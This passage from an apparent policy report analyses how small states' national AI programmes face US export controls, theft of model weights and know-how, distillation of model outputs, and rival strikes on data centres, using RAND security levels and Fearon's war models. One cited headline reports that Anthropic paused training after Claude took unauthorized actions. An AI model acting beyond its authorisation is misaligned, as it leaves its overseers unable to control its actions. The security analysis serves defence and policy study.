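The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security,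 and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Lawyers at the firm found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. The department had also advised since 2009 that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. But the department could act without a new law or a public consultation, and a laboratory can lose its tools in an evening, long before a court rules.

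Although allied users were not the target, the cut-off reportedly affected Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the European Union had only just negotiated access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. Leicht argues that the administration had a domestic security worry, used the strongest tool available at short notice, and did not seriously consider the effect on allies.

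The practical harm to a foreign laboratory was probably small. It lost the newest model for less than three weeks and could return to an older one the same evening. The episode matters more as a precedent, because the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Switching to another American supplier would give only limited protection. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to restrict its latest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

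### The November rule on remote access to chips

The US bans the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

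BIS restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The two-site country could exceed it by renting 1 per cent of its chips to a Chinese customer.

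The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner needs American permission, even if the owner had no part in importing them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. The rule changes little for now for an allied state that trains models for its own use, but Washington has claimed some control over how foreign owners use chips they have already bought.

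New shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need a US licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Singapore's national AI programme builds on a Chinese open-weight model, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, but it would need Washington's approval to expand using advanced American chips.

Within about a week of the rule, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on that list. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* quotes a cloud company executive complaining that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, although the 90-day period for obtaining one had already begun. As in June, the measure quickly affected buyers who had nothing to do with the danger it targeted.

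Anonymous sources forecast serious delays for Chinese laboratories. Moonshot, which rents much of its computing power overseas, expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. Its next flagship model could slip to mid-2027. Z.AI had hoped to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but the new limits could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

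It is too early to check these forecasts. Operators already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Another reason GLM-5.5 was late was that American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that limits on distillation take effect sooner, because developers use other models' answers mainly to refine a model after its basic training. Limits on computing power hurt a developer later, when it needs tens of thousands of chips for its next large training run.

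The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that restrictions on chips and models have left Chinese developers up to nine months behind the leading Western models, compared with three to six months in September. Restrictions on this scale slow a determined developer but don't stop it. Moonshot has turned to Google's and Meta's models for training data and is looking for computing power in Europe, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

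A small state would have fewer alternatives. It has no domestic chipmaker like Huawei, and Huawei seems unlikely to export many chips to a small programme in the near future, because the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to provide enough capacity for training within China. A small programme that rented most of its computing power would probably lose more time than Moonshot expects to.

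### Whether denial makes a strike less likely

A government that can refuse an export licence has little reason to bomb the country seeking it. Refusal costs far less than a war, kills nobody and can be lifted by another letter, as it was in June. This argument is convincing for the United States. It is hard to imagine Washington attacking a data centre in a friendly country when it could stop the next delivery of chips.

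A hostile neighbour that supplies no chips or models cannot withhold them. Iran, for example, had never sold the chips in the Emirati data centres it attacked. Such a neighbour can try to persuade the supplier to impose an embargo, but its other options are sabotage and force. An easy way to withhold chips and models mainly makes a strike less likely from states that already had little reason to attack.

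An embargo by the supplier could make an attack more worthwhile for the neighbour. The longer a data centre takes to replace, the longer its loss delays the programme, and under an embargo the country may be unable to replace it at all. But an embargoed programme also falls further behind every month, which gives the neighbour reason to wait. The embargo deals with much of the problem if the neighbour fears what the programme might become in five years. If it instead fears something the existing chips already do, such as helping to plan cyberattacks, the embargo leaves that danger in place and makes the damage from an attack last longer.

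Supplier countries may also be unwilling to sustain an embargo because their companies lose money. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although this includes some sales to Taiwan and China. When Washington blocked sales of its H20 chip to China that year, the company wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and lost another $2.5 billion of sales in one quarter, according to Patria.cz's *Nvidia zastavuje výrobu čipů H20 pro čínský trh*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the United States benefits when other countries build their AI on American technology.

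Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes how the White House reversed the H20 ban within months. In January 2026 a new rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. If Washington relaxed its controls on its main rival, an ally might reasonably hope for similar treatment. Leicht considers Nvidia's interest in more customers the strongest asset a middle-power project would have.

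A single small state should not count on it, however. South Korea's planned purchase for its frontier project is worth about $2.9 billion, less than 3 per cent of what Nvidia booked through Singapore. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to another buyer and lose nothing. Its influence also varies with politics in Washington. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November rule, which came days after Huang briefly resigned over a scandal involving suspected chip smuggling. Even after Huang returned, people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times they saw little sign of Nvidia holding back from enforcing the rule.

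### The two-site country after a cut-off

Suppose the two-site country loses all new chips, spare parts and foreign-run models on the same day, but still owns and operates both data centres. The table assumes that 5 to 10 per cent of its chips fail each year, which is a guess, and that nobody can replace them. It also assumes that a leading company's computing power doubles every year. The last column shows the country's computing power relative to that company's, set to 100 on the day of the cut-off.

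| Months since the cut-off | Chips still working | Computing power relative to a leading company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87,000 | 100 |
| 6 | 82,500 to 84,800 | 67 to 69 |
| 12 | 78,300 to 82,700 | 45 to 48 |
| 24 | 70,500 to 78,500 | 20 to 23 |

For the first six months after supplies were cut off, the programme would look almost normal from outside. A training run with six months left would finish less than a week late. A strike on the main site would delay the same run by nine months, assuming the site took a year to replace. The public service would continue because the country runs its own model on its own chips.

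The researchers would lose their foreign coding agents on the first day. They could switch to the national model, which is a year behind the frontier, or to a better open-weight model. Epoch AI put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. At the pace METR measured, a model that far behind can complete tasks only a third to a quarter as long. The researchers would have to do more of the work themselves, and every later experiment would take longer.

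After twelve months the country could still train a model as large as its last one, and better methods might make the new one better. But it would lack the larger cluster it would otherwise have bought. It could still download open-weight models as long as foreign developers kept publishing them.

By 24 months the country would have little chance of staying only a year behind with a model of its own. The number of working chips may overstate what it could do, since large training runs also need network switches, cooling pumps and power equipment. One broken switch without a spare could idle many healthy chips. Running finished models is less demanding, because the country can spread that work over small groups of machines.

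These estimates would be wrong if the supplier could disable the chips remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over fears that the H20 contained a tracking device or a remote off-switch, which Huang denied. The estimates would also be wrong if an American company operated the two sites, as Lutnick's terms for allies required, because Washington could then order it to stop work at both. Without a remote off-switch or an American operator, an embargo would leave about four-fifths or more of the chips running after two years, and the hostile neighbour would still have most of its original reason to worry.

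## Whether the model weights can be stolen, and what theft changes

A hostile neighbour that doesn't control a small programme's chip supply can still try to steal its model weights. Even the leading American companies cannot yet stop the most capable states from stealing theirs, and a small programme is probably an easier target. It is less certain that anyone would try, because a thief can already download better models than most small programmes have. The possibility of theft may also reduce the risk of attack, since a rival that can copy a programme's models would lose that source by destroying it.

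### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024) based its security levels on interviews with more than 30 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity by the money, skill, staff and existing access behind them, and defined each security level by the class of attack it should withstand.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Independent layers of security |
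|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers, which can each run more than 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

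SL4 and SL5 both concern attacks by states, and they differ in how much priority the state gives to stealing the model. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

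RAND lists 38 possible attacks in nine categories. Four categories are familiar from ordinary cybersecurity: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing the main security system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five cover AI-specific attacks, entering or eavesdropping on isolated networks, physical intrusion, compromised suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with excellent software defences can still lose its model if someone bribes a technician.

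### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that neither fully meets SL3.

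The rating is believable because Anthropic had already admitted much of it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), the company conceded in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic told the Financial Times that protecting the most powerful models is a national security matter that needs both government and industry. OpenAI said it uses several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema published.

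Better security takes time as well as money. A few days before the story, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment, or how well it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. At the pace METR measured, the frontier's time horizon grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks.

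The work also takes people. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In November Amodei said that dozens of employees had moved to security, safeguards and alignment, and that over 100 more would follow. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company has also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and replaced some outside software with its own. The assessments behind the SL3 rating may predate some of these changes.

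### What a small programme can expect

If two of the world's best-funded developers are at about SL3, a national programme with a small fraction of their staff is more likely to be at SL2 or lower. This is an inference from funding and staffing, and a given programme could do better. The difference matters because the likely thieves at SL3 are mostly states, while at SL2 they also include criminal gangs and the programme's own employees. A gang has no use for most national models, but it could sell a copy or demand a ransom.

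A small programme also faces attackers whose tools were expensive to develop but are cheap to reuse. According to RAND, states build up stocks of unpublished software flaws and use them in many operations. A neighbour might never pay for a new tool just to steal from a minor AI laboratory, but it might use one it already has for other targets. South Korea faces a serious attacker in North Korea, which spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, according to a 2015 estimate cited by RAND. That is two to four times the annualised cost of renting the GPUs for all three teams in South Korea's model contest.

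A small programme has some security advantages. Using a modern cloud provider gives a developer many basic protections. A small programme may also have fewer people with access to the weights and less software to check. A leading laboratory's code can run to billions of lines, according to IFP (the Institute for Progress). A state-backed programme can also ask its own intelligence service for help, though how much this helps depends on how good the service is. Rosen argues that American companies need the same kind of help from Washington, including access to classified assessments of the threat.

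The best evidence from an actual small programme is a leak at Mistral. In January 2024 its chief executive confirmed that a model close in performance to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had leaked. RAND lists the case beside the leak of a Meta model in March 2023. Because both were leaks, they are weak evidence about a foreign intelligence service's chances of breaking in, but they show that a company can lose control of one of its better models without an attack on its data centre.

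### What SL5 would require

The SL5 Task Force, which includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, is trying to make the highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, so the full standard will be longer.

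The developer would do its research and training on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would be kept in enclaves, which are more isolated systems that run only code staff have tested and signed. A physical limit on the enclave's outgoing connection would keep a thief from quickly removing a large file, even if every other defence had failed. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to copy out, compared with under half an hour on a ten-gigabit line.

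Each enclave has to fit in one building, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The two-site country would have to choose between that protection and pooling its two data centres for a single training run.

The building would have sealed, windowless rooms with shielding against stray radio signals, and at least two vetted people would have to be present at all times. Vetting would have five tiers, with closer monitoring for those nearest the weights. The drafters doubt that a private company can vet people well enough without a government's help. A national programme has an advantage here because the government already runs security checks on its own officials.

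A small programme has no such advantage with hardware. SL5 needs chips that protect the model even when an attacker controls the computer around them, and current products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends partly on a separate processor. A buyer that wants changes has to approach the manufacturer while the chip is still in design. South Korea, with a planned order of 10,000 GPUs, would probably have to accept whatever security features the largest customers had negotiated.

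RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a secure facility for running finished models that could be built today with proven technology. The facility's limited connections and fixed software make it unsuitable for a popular public service, but RAND recommends it for national security work. A small state could use such a facility for one sensitive military model and accept weaker protection for its other models.

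Most small programmes do not need SL5. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that SL5 makes sense only for a project important enough to attract a highly capable state's top-priority operations. An attacker willing to spend $1 billion could instead rent the GPUs for South Korea's three contest teams for more than five years.

### Why know-how is harder to guard

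A programme can lose its advantage even if its weights are never stolen, because others can also obtain its researchers' knowledge of how to train models well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies how a developer might protect that knowledge. It defines algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve an AI system, such as a better way to clean training data or a trick that makes a finished model run faster.

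Weights are one large file that few people need to copy, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and many employees need it to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable ideas are also short. Experts at the study's workshop gave the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, which could leak through an overheard phone call. A limit on outgoing data would not stop an employee from describing such an idea in conversation.

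Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend compartmentalising knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Their five levels of protection for know-how match the levels for weights. The lower levels resemble good ordinary practice. The top two could involve isolated offices, government-standard vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and conversations. Those restrictions would be especially hard on a small country that relies on foreign researchers and university partners, and they would also slow the work.

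A thief can run a stolen model at once, but the model will become outdated. A stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival with no serious programme of its own could only sell the stolen method or keep it for later.

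The United States and China are unlikely to learn much from the know-how of a programme a year behind the frontier, but a neighbour that is further behind still could. Any thief also risks stealing a method that other researchers independently discover and publish within weeks.

### Copying abilities through distillation

In distillation, the copier trains its own model on answers collected through the target model's public service, so it doesn't need to break in or take the weights. The copier still needs a reasonably good model to start from.

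Copiers used more than 100 million prompts in one attack on a Google model this year, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, which draws on a Google threat report from September. They spread the prompts over thousands of stolen logins and fake accounts to hide their source. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, the answers would total 100 billion tokens. RAND estimated in 2024 that a model could generate 1,000 tokens for less than half a cent, so generating all the answers would cost under $500,000. Newer models may cost more to run, but this is a tiny fraction of the billions that the two-site country spent on its data centres.

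American developers treat distillation as a form of theft. Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The White House has issued a memo on distillation, and Congress is considering a Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, but IAPS's *Scaling Securely* finds that gaps remain.

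A developer can make distillation harder by limiting each customer's queries and closing suspicious accounts. Preventing it entirely would require keeping outsiders away from the model, which would defeat the purpose of a programme meant to serve the public. Few rivals would choose to distil a small programme's model, because the same effort spent on a frontier model would produce a more capable copy. They would have more reason to do so if the model contained knowledge that others lack, such as knowledge of a little-used language or of how a particular government works.

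### Which thefts are confirmed

Criminals have stolen at least one privately developed AI model this year. ITmedia reports that intruders stole a health organisation's own AI model and drug research, then threatened to publish the data unless it paid. Attackers also took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI, for extortion. Google's analysts also counted governments and armed forces among the targets of attacks on AI-related assets. Neither victim was training a frontier model. The health case matters for small programmes because the thieves targeted a specialised model at an organisation whose main business was not AI.

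The evidence that any state has stolen a frontier model's weights is much weaker. In April an online group gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos. A security expert quoted by Fortune (2026) concluded that China must have breached it already. That was a guess, and unauthorised access to a model does not necessarily include its weights. Semafor later reported that fear of access by a China-linked group had helped prompt the US export-control order in June. AInauten's *China may have accessed Mythos* calls that account unconfirmed and notes that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised China in their talks. The Financial Times' story in December was about weak defences, and Ynet, an Israeli news site, found no evidence in it that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models.

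The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said the great majority of the advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A thief that wants to use a copied model quietly also has good reason to hide the theft.

### What a thief would gain from a small programme

The two-site country's best model is a year behind the frontier, while GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, is only six to seven months behind. A state that stole the country's model would therefore be taking a risk to get something five or six months older than a free alternative. At the pace METR measured, the free model could handle tasks roughly three times as long. South Korea's best model is open-weight, so nobody needs to steal it.

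A general-purpose model is worth stealing for its abilities only if it is better than the best open-weight model available at the time. A programme that moved to within three or four months of the frontier would have such a model and would need much stronger security than before. The same could happen without any improvement in its model if foreign developers stopped publishing their weights.

Specialised models are different because nobody publishes a substitute. Suppose the two-site country trains a model on its own radar recordings to identify incoming drones. Even if the model is small and far from the frontier, a neighbour with a copy could test drones against it in private until it found a type the model missed. The recordings would be just as useful, since they show what the radar can see. A thief might also recover some of the contents of intelligence reports from a model trained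 on them.

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Holding a two-terabyte model in memory takes about a dozen of Nvidia's B200s, so a thief with 1,200 of them could run about 100 copies. The two-site country could run more than 7,000 if all 87,000 of its chips were B200s. Each copy can serve many users, so even 100 are enough to help a ministry or a team of hackers. But 1,200 chips are too few to match a rival that uses AI throughout its economy, and far too few to train a successor. A drone-recognition model might run on a single chip, so almost any thief could use it.

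### When a rival prefers the programme intact

A rival's aims of theft and sabotage can conflict. A spy service that is quietly copying each new model loses its source when the air force bombs the data centre. Published work tends to list the two aims together. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, write that states have strong incentives to acquire powerful models or to prevent rivals from acquiring them.

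A small calculation makes the conflict clearer. Let *H* be the harm that a rival expects from the programme over the next few years, *d* the share of that harm that a strike would prevent, and *C* the cost of striking, including retaliation. Without theft, a strike is worthwhile if:

*dH* > *C*

Now suppose the rival can copy the programme's models. Let *r* be the share of the harm that it avoids by having the same models, and *V* the value of future copies to its own economy and research. It would lose *V* by striking, so a strike is now worthwhile only if:

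*d*(1 − *r*)*H* > *C* + *V*

In an invented example, *H* is 100, *d* is 0.5 and *C* is 30. Without theft, a strike prevents 50 units of harm and the rival loses 30 by striking, so it attacks. If copying removes 60 per cent of the harm and future copies are worth 5 to the rival, a strike prevents only 20 units and the rival loses 35, because it also gives up those copies. It then does better to leave the programme alone and keep stealing.

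The result depends mostly on *r*, the share of the harm that a stolen copy offsets. If the rival fears falling behind economically, a copy can offset much of the harm, as long as the rival has enough chips to run it. If the rival fears that the model will help plan air raids against it, owning the same model gives little protection. With *r* at 0.1, the rival avoids 45 units of harm by striking and loses 35, so it still attacks. Theft therefore reduces the danger of a strike most when the programme is civilian.

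A rival that plans to steal the finished model also gives up its best chance to strike, because it has to wait until training ends. By then, a strike can no longer delay that model if a copy survives.

Copying a model can also show a rival that its fears are exaggerated. A state that sees a new data centre across the border may assume the worst about what is being trained there. If it steals the model and tests it, it may find that the model is a year behind and no threat. Strong security prevents this reassurance, and a neighbour that can see only a guarded, windowless building may raise its estimate of *H*. A government could provide some of the same reassurance by letting outsiders test its civilian models.

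None of this helps once the rival has taken everything it expects to want. *V* then falls to zero, and the rival may see a benefit in being the only one able to run the model at scale. A rival seems unlikely to reach that point with general-purpose models, since a better one is usually due within months. It is more plausible with a military model just before a war. If a state copied its neighbour's drone-recognition model and found a drone that the model missed, it would have more reason to attack, though its first target might be an airfield rather than the compute.

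### The third state's problem

Poor security may turn a country that has no quarrel with the programme into an enemy. Suppose the two-site country is friendly to state A, but state B, which is hostile to A, is likely to steal the model. State A might want to destroy the model's data centre before B gets a copy.

This motive is real in principle but applies in few cases. A would have to strike before the theft, because bombing the original data centre would not destroy B's copy. Since B can only steal a finished model, and the owner can keep copies elsewhere, A would have to attack during training or accept that a copy might survive for B to find. The model would also have to give B something it could not download or distil from another source, which a model from a programme a year behind the frontier would not.

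State A usually also has options less drastic than an attack. It can help the two-site country improve its security, make chip deliveries conditional on better protection, or threaten the thief. If Semafor's account of the June order is right, Washington responded to a suspected breach of one of the world's strongest models by restricting access to it. A hostile State A with no influence over the programme is more dangerous, though it would probably already have had its own reasons to attack.

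Publishing the weights removes the motive to steal them. In the calculation above, the rival gets the benefits of copying without the effort, so it still has a reason to leave the programme intact. State A no longer has a theft to prevent, though it might try to stop the next release. Open release has other drawbacks, and it doesn't protect unpublished data, know-how or military models. The data centres also remain just as attractive a target for a neighbour that wants to stop the next model.

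## Whether a rival gains by attacking early

A neighbour that wants to stop a small programme's next model would, in most cases, probably be no better off attacking than waiting, because a model a year behind the frontier gives its owner little that a rival should fear. But attacking a country that cannot hit back carries little risk, so a small or mistaken fear might be enough to prompt an attack. The 2026 attacks on data centres had other purposes, so the main evidence comes from theories of war and studies of the United States and China.

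### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides value, so two rational states should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why they sometimes fail. Each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. A state may also be unable to commit itself to a bargain, and preventive war results from this problem.

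In Fearon's model, a rising state, A, and a declining state, B, divide something of value in every period. A proposes a division, and B accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war decides the division for ever. A would win with probability *p*₁ now and with a higher probability, *p*₂, from the next period on. War reduces B's payoff by *k*. Both states value the next period at *δ* times the present one, where *δ* is between 0 and 1.

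Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B will accept without fighting. A may sincerely promise today to ask for less, but nobody can hold it to that promise later. B therefore compares a war now with the best that A can offer, which is the whole prize in this period and a poor bargain from then on. B attacks if:

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *k*(1 − *δ*)²

B attacks when its coming loss of power is large compared with what a war would cost it. Suppose *δ* is 0.9 and A's chance of winning is 25 per cent. If that chance is about to rise to 30 per cent, the left side is 0.02, and B attacks if war costs it less than 2 units, where one unit is the value of holding the whole prize for one period and holding it for ever is worth 10. If A's chance is about to rise only to 27 per cent, the left side is negative and B does not attack even if war costs it nothing, because what A can concede today more than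 makes up for what B loses later.

A small programme may shift power too little to give a rival a reason to fight. If AI raised the two-site country's chance of winning a war against its neighbour by two percentage points, the country could offer the neighbour enough to prevent an attack. If the rise were five points, it might not be able to offer enough. Nobody has measured how much a national language model adds to a country's chance of winning a war, but two points seems a lot for a model worse than one the neighbour can download.

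In the model, B fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. Fearon gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling more oil would have given it bargaining power over a country that depended on oil. A neighbour could therefore fear the two-site country's AI even if it did not think that country's government was aggressive, and friendly speeches would not remove the fear. The rising state can sometimes avoid the problem by giving up part of its new strength, as European states did when they compensated rivals for their own territorial gains.

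Fearon does not claim that this logic often causes wars by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, and he thinks this made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. He cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough to cause a war. If so, a small AI programme is more likely to worsen an existing quarrel than to start a new one.

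The model also overstates what a raid on a data centre can achieve, because a war in the model settles the dispute permanently. If replacement took a year, destroying the two-site country's main site would delay its current AI model by about nine months, and the neighbour would then face the same decision again.

### Why pre-emption rarely applies

Fearon treats pre-emptive war separately, using the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone.

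For states, let *p*f be the chance that a state wins if it attacks first, *p*s its chance if the other side attacks first, and *K* the two sides' costs of fighting added together, as a share of what they are fighting over. No peaceful bargain can hold if:

*p*f − *p*s > *K*

The advantage of striking first rules out a peaceful bargain only if it exceeds the total losses from the war. If striking first just reduces the attacker's losses, without improving its chance of winning, the range of acceptable bargains narrows but some remain.

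A data centre that only trains a language model barely affects a neighbour's incentive to attack first, because destroying it does not improve the neighbour's chances in a war next week. The incentive grows if the programme supports a weapon that is ready for use. Suppose the neighbour would win with a probability of 55 per cent if it attacked first and 45 per cent if it attacked second, and that the combined cost of war is 0.2. The difference of 0.1 is smaller than the cost of war, so peace can hold. Now suppose the country runs its air-defence software at the main site, and a surprise attack there would leave its radars useless. If this raises the neighbour's chance of winning by attacking first to 70 per cent, the difference becomes 0.25, which exceeds the cost of war, and no bargain is safe.

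The advantage of striking first may rarely be enough to cause a war by itself. Fearon points out that European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in this advantage, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. He also cites Robert Powell's argument, against Schelling, that reciprocal fear alone does not drive rational adversaries to war. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic commitment problem underlies both preventive and pre-emptive attacks. The difference still matters to a government planning a data centre, because it can avoid the pre-emptive danger by keeping ready-to-use weapons off the site.

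### What a strike has to be worth

A government considering a raid on two buildings can make a simpler calculation than Fearon's. Let *L* be the loss that the programme might cause it, *π* the chance that the programme does cause it, and *f* the share of the loss that a strike would avert. The strike has a direct cost, *c*, in aircraft, missiles and diplomatic damage, and an expected cost from retaliation, *r*. A strike is better than doing nothing if:

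*fπL* > *c* + *r*

This is the same comparison as in the theft calculation, but it separates the size of the feared loss from its probability, and retaliation from the other drawbacks of attacking.

As an illustration, let *L* be 1,000, *f* 0.5, *c* 3 and *r* 5. The rival would lose 8 by striking and avert a loss of 500 if the danger were real, so the strike is worthwhile once *π* passes 1.6 per cent. If the rival instead expects retaliation worth 400, perhaps because the country has a nuclear-armed ally that would respond, the threshold rises to about 81 per cent. A rival that expects little retaliation might therefore attack a programme it is almost sure is harmless, while one that expects heavy retaliation would hold back from the same programme even if it thought the danger more likely than not.

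The next table shows the lowest *π* at which a strike is worthwhile, with *f* held at 0.5 and *c* at 3. "Never" means that the attacker would lose more by striking than the strike could avert, even if the danger were certain.

| Loss the rival fears (*L*) | Retaliation of 5 | Retaliation of 40 | Retaliation of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 81% |
| 100 | 16% | 86% | Never |
| 10 | Never | Never | Never |

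Small size lowers both sides of the inequality, with opposite effects on a rival's incentive to attack. A small programme threatens a smaller loss and is less likely to cause it, which weakens the motive to attack. But the state behind it usually has fewer ways to retaliate and fewer targets to defend, which makes attacking easier and less risky. If the loss a rival fears and the total loss it would suffer by attacking both fall to a tenth, the threshold for attacking does not change. A small state is therefore safer than a large one only if its size reduces the threat it poses more than it reduces its ability to impose losses on an attacker.

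For a general-purpose model a year behind the frontier, the threat probably shrinks faster. *L* should include only the harm that the country could not do with a free model. The neighbour might sensibly fear the compute, because 87,000 chips can run thousands of copies of any model, including a free one. It might also fear a military model trained on data that nobody else has.

A strike may also avert more or less than half of the loss. If the neighbour expects the harm to be spread evenly over the next five years, a nine-month delay would avert 15 per cent of it, and the threshold with low retaliation would rise from 1.6 to 5.3 per cent. If the attack destroyed both sites and replacing them took three years, it would avert 60 per cent of the harm and the threshold would fall to 1.3 per cent. But the neighbour might care much more about certain months. If it planned to invade next spring,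 a nine-month delay could be worth almost the whole of *L*.

The calculation is different for a rival that controls the supply of chips. Suppose withholding them averts 0.4 of the loss and costs 1. It is then better than doing nothing once *π* passes 0.25 per cent, and a strike that averts half is better still only if:

0.5*πL* − 8 > 0.4*πL* − 1

With *L* at 1,000, this requires *π* to be above 7 per cent, because the strike averts only a tenth more of the loss than the embargo does and has an extra cost of 7. If a strike averted just 15 per cent of the loss, or if the rival expected retaliation of 400, striking would never be the better choice. For a hostile neighbour with no chips to withhold, the threshold stays at 1.6 per cent.

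### When to strike

The inequality compares striking now with never striking, but a rival can also wait a month and decide again. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied this problem for nuclear weapons in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state builds a bomb over time and its opponent sees the progress only imperfectly. The calculation below is much simpler than theirs, but it shows why a programme's progress can matter more than its existence.

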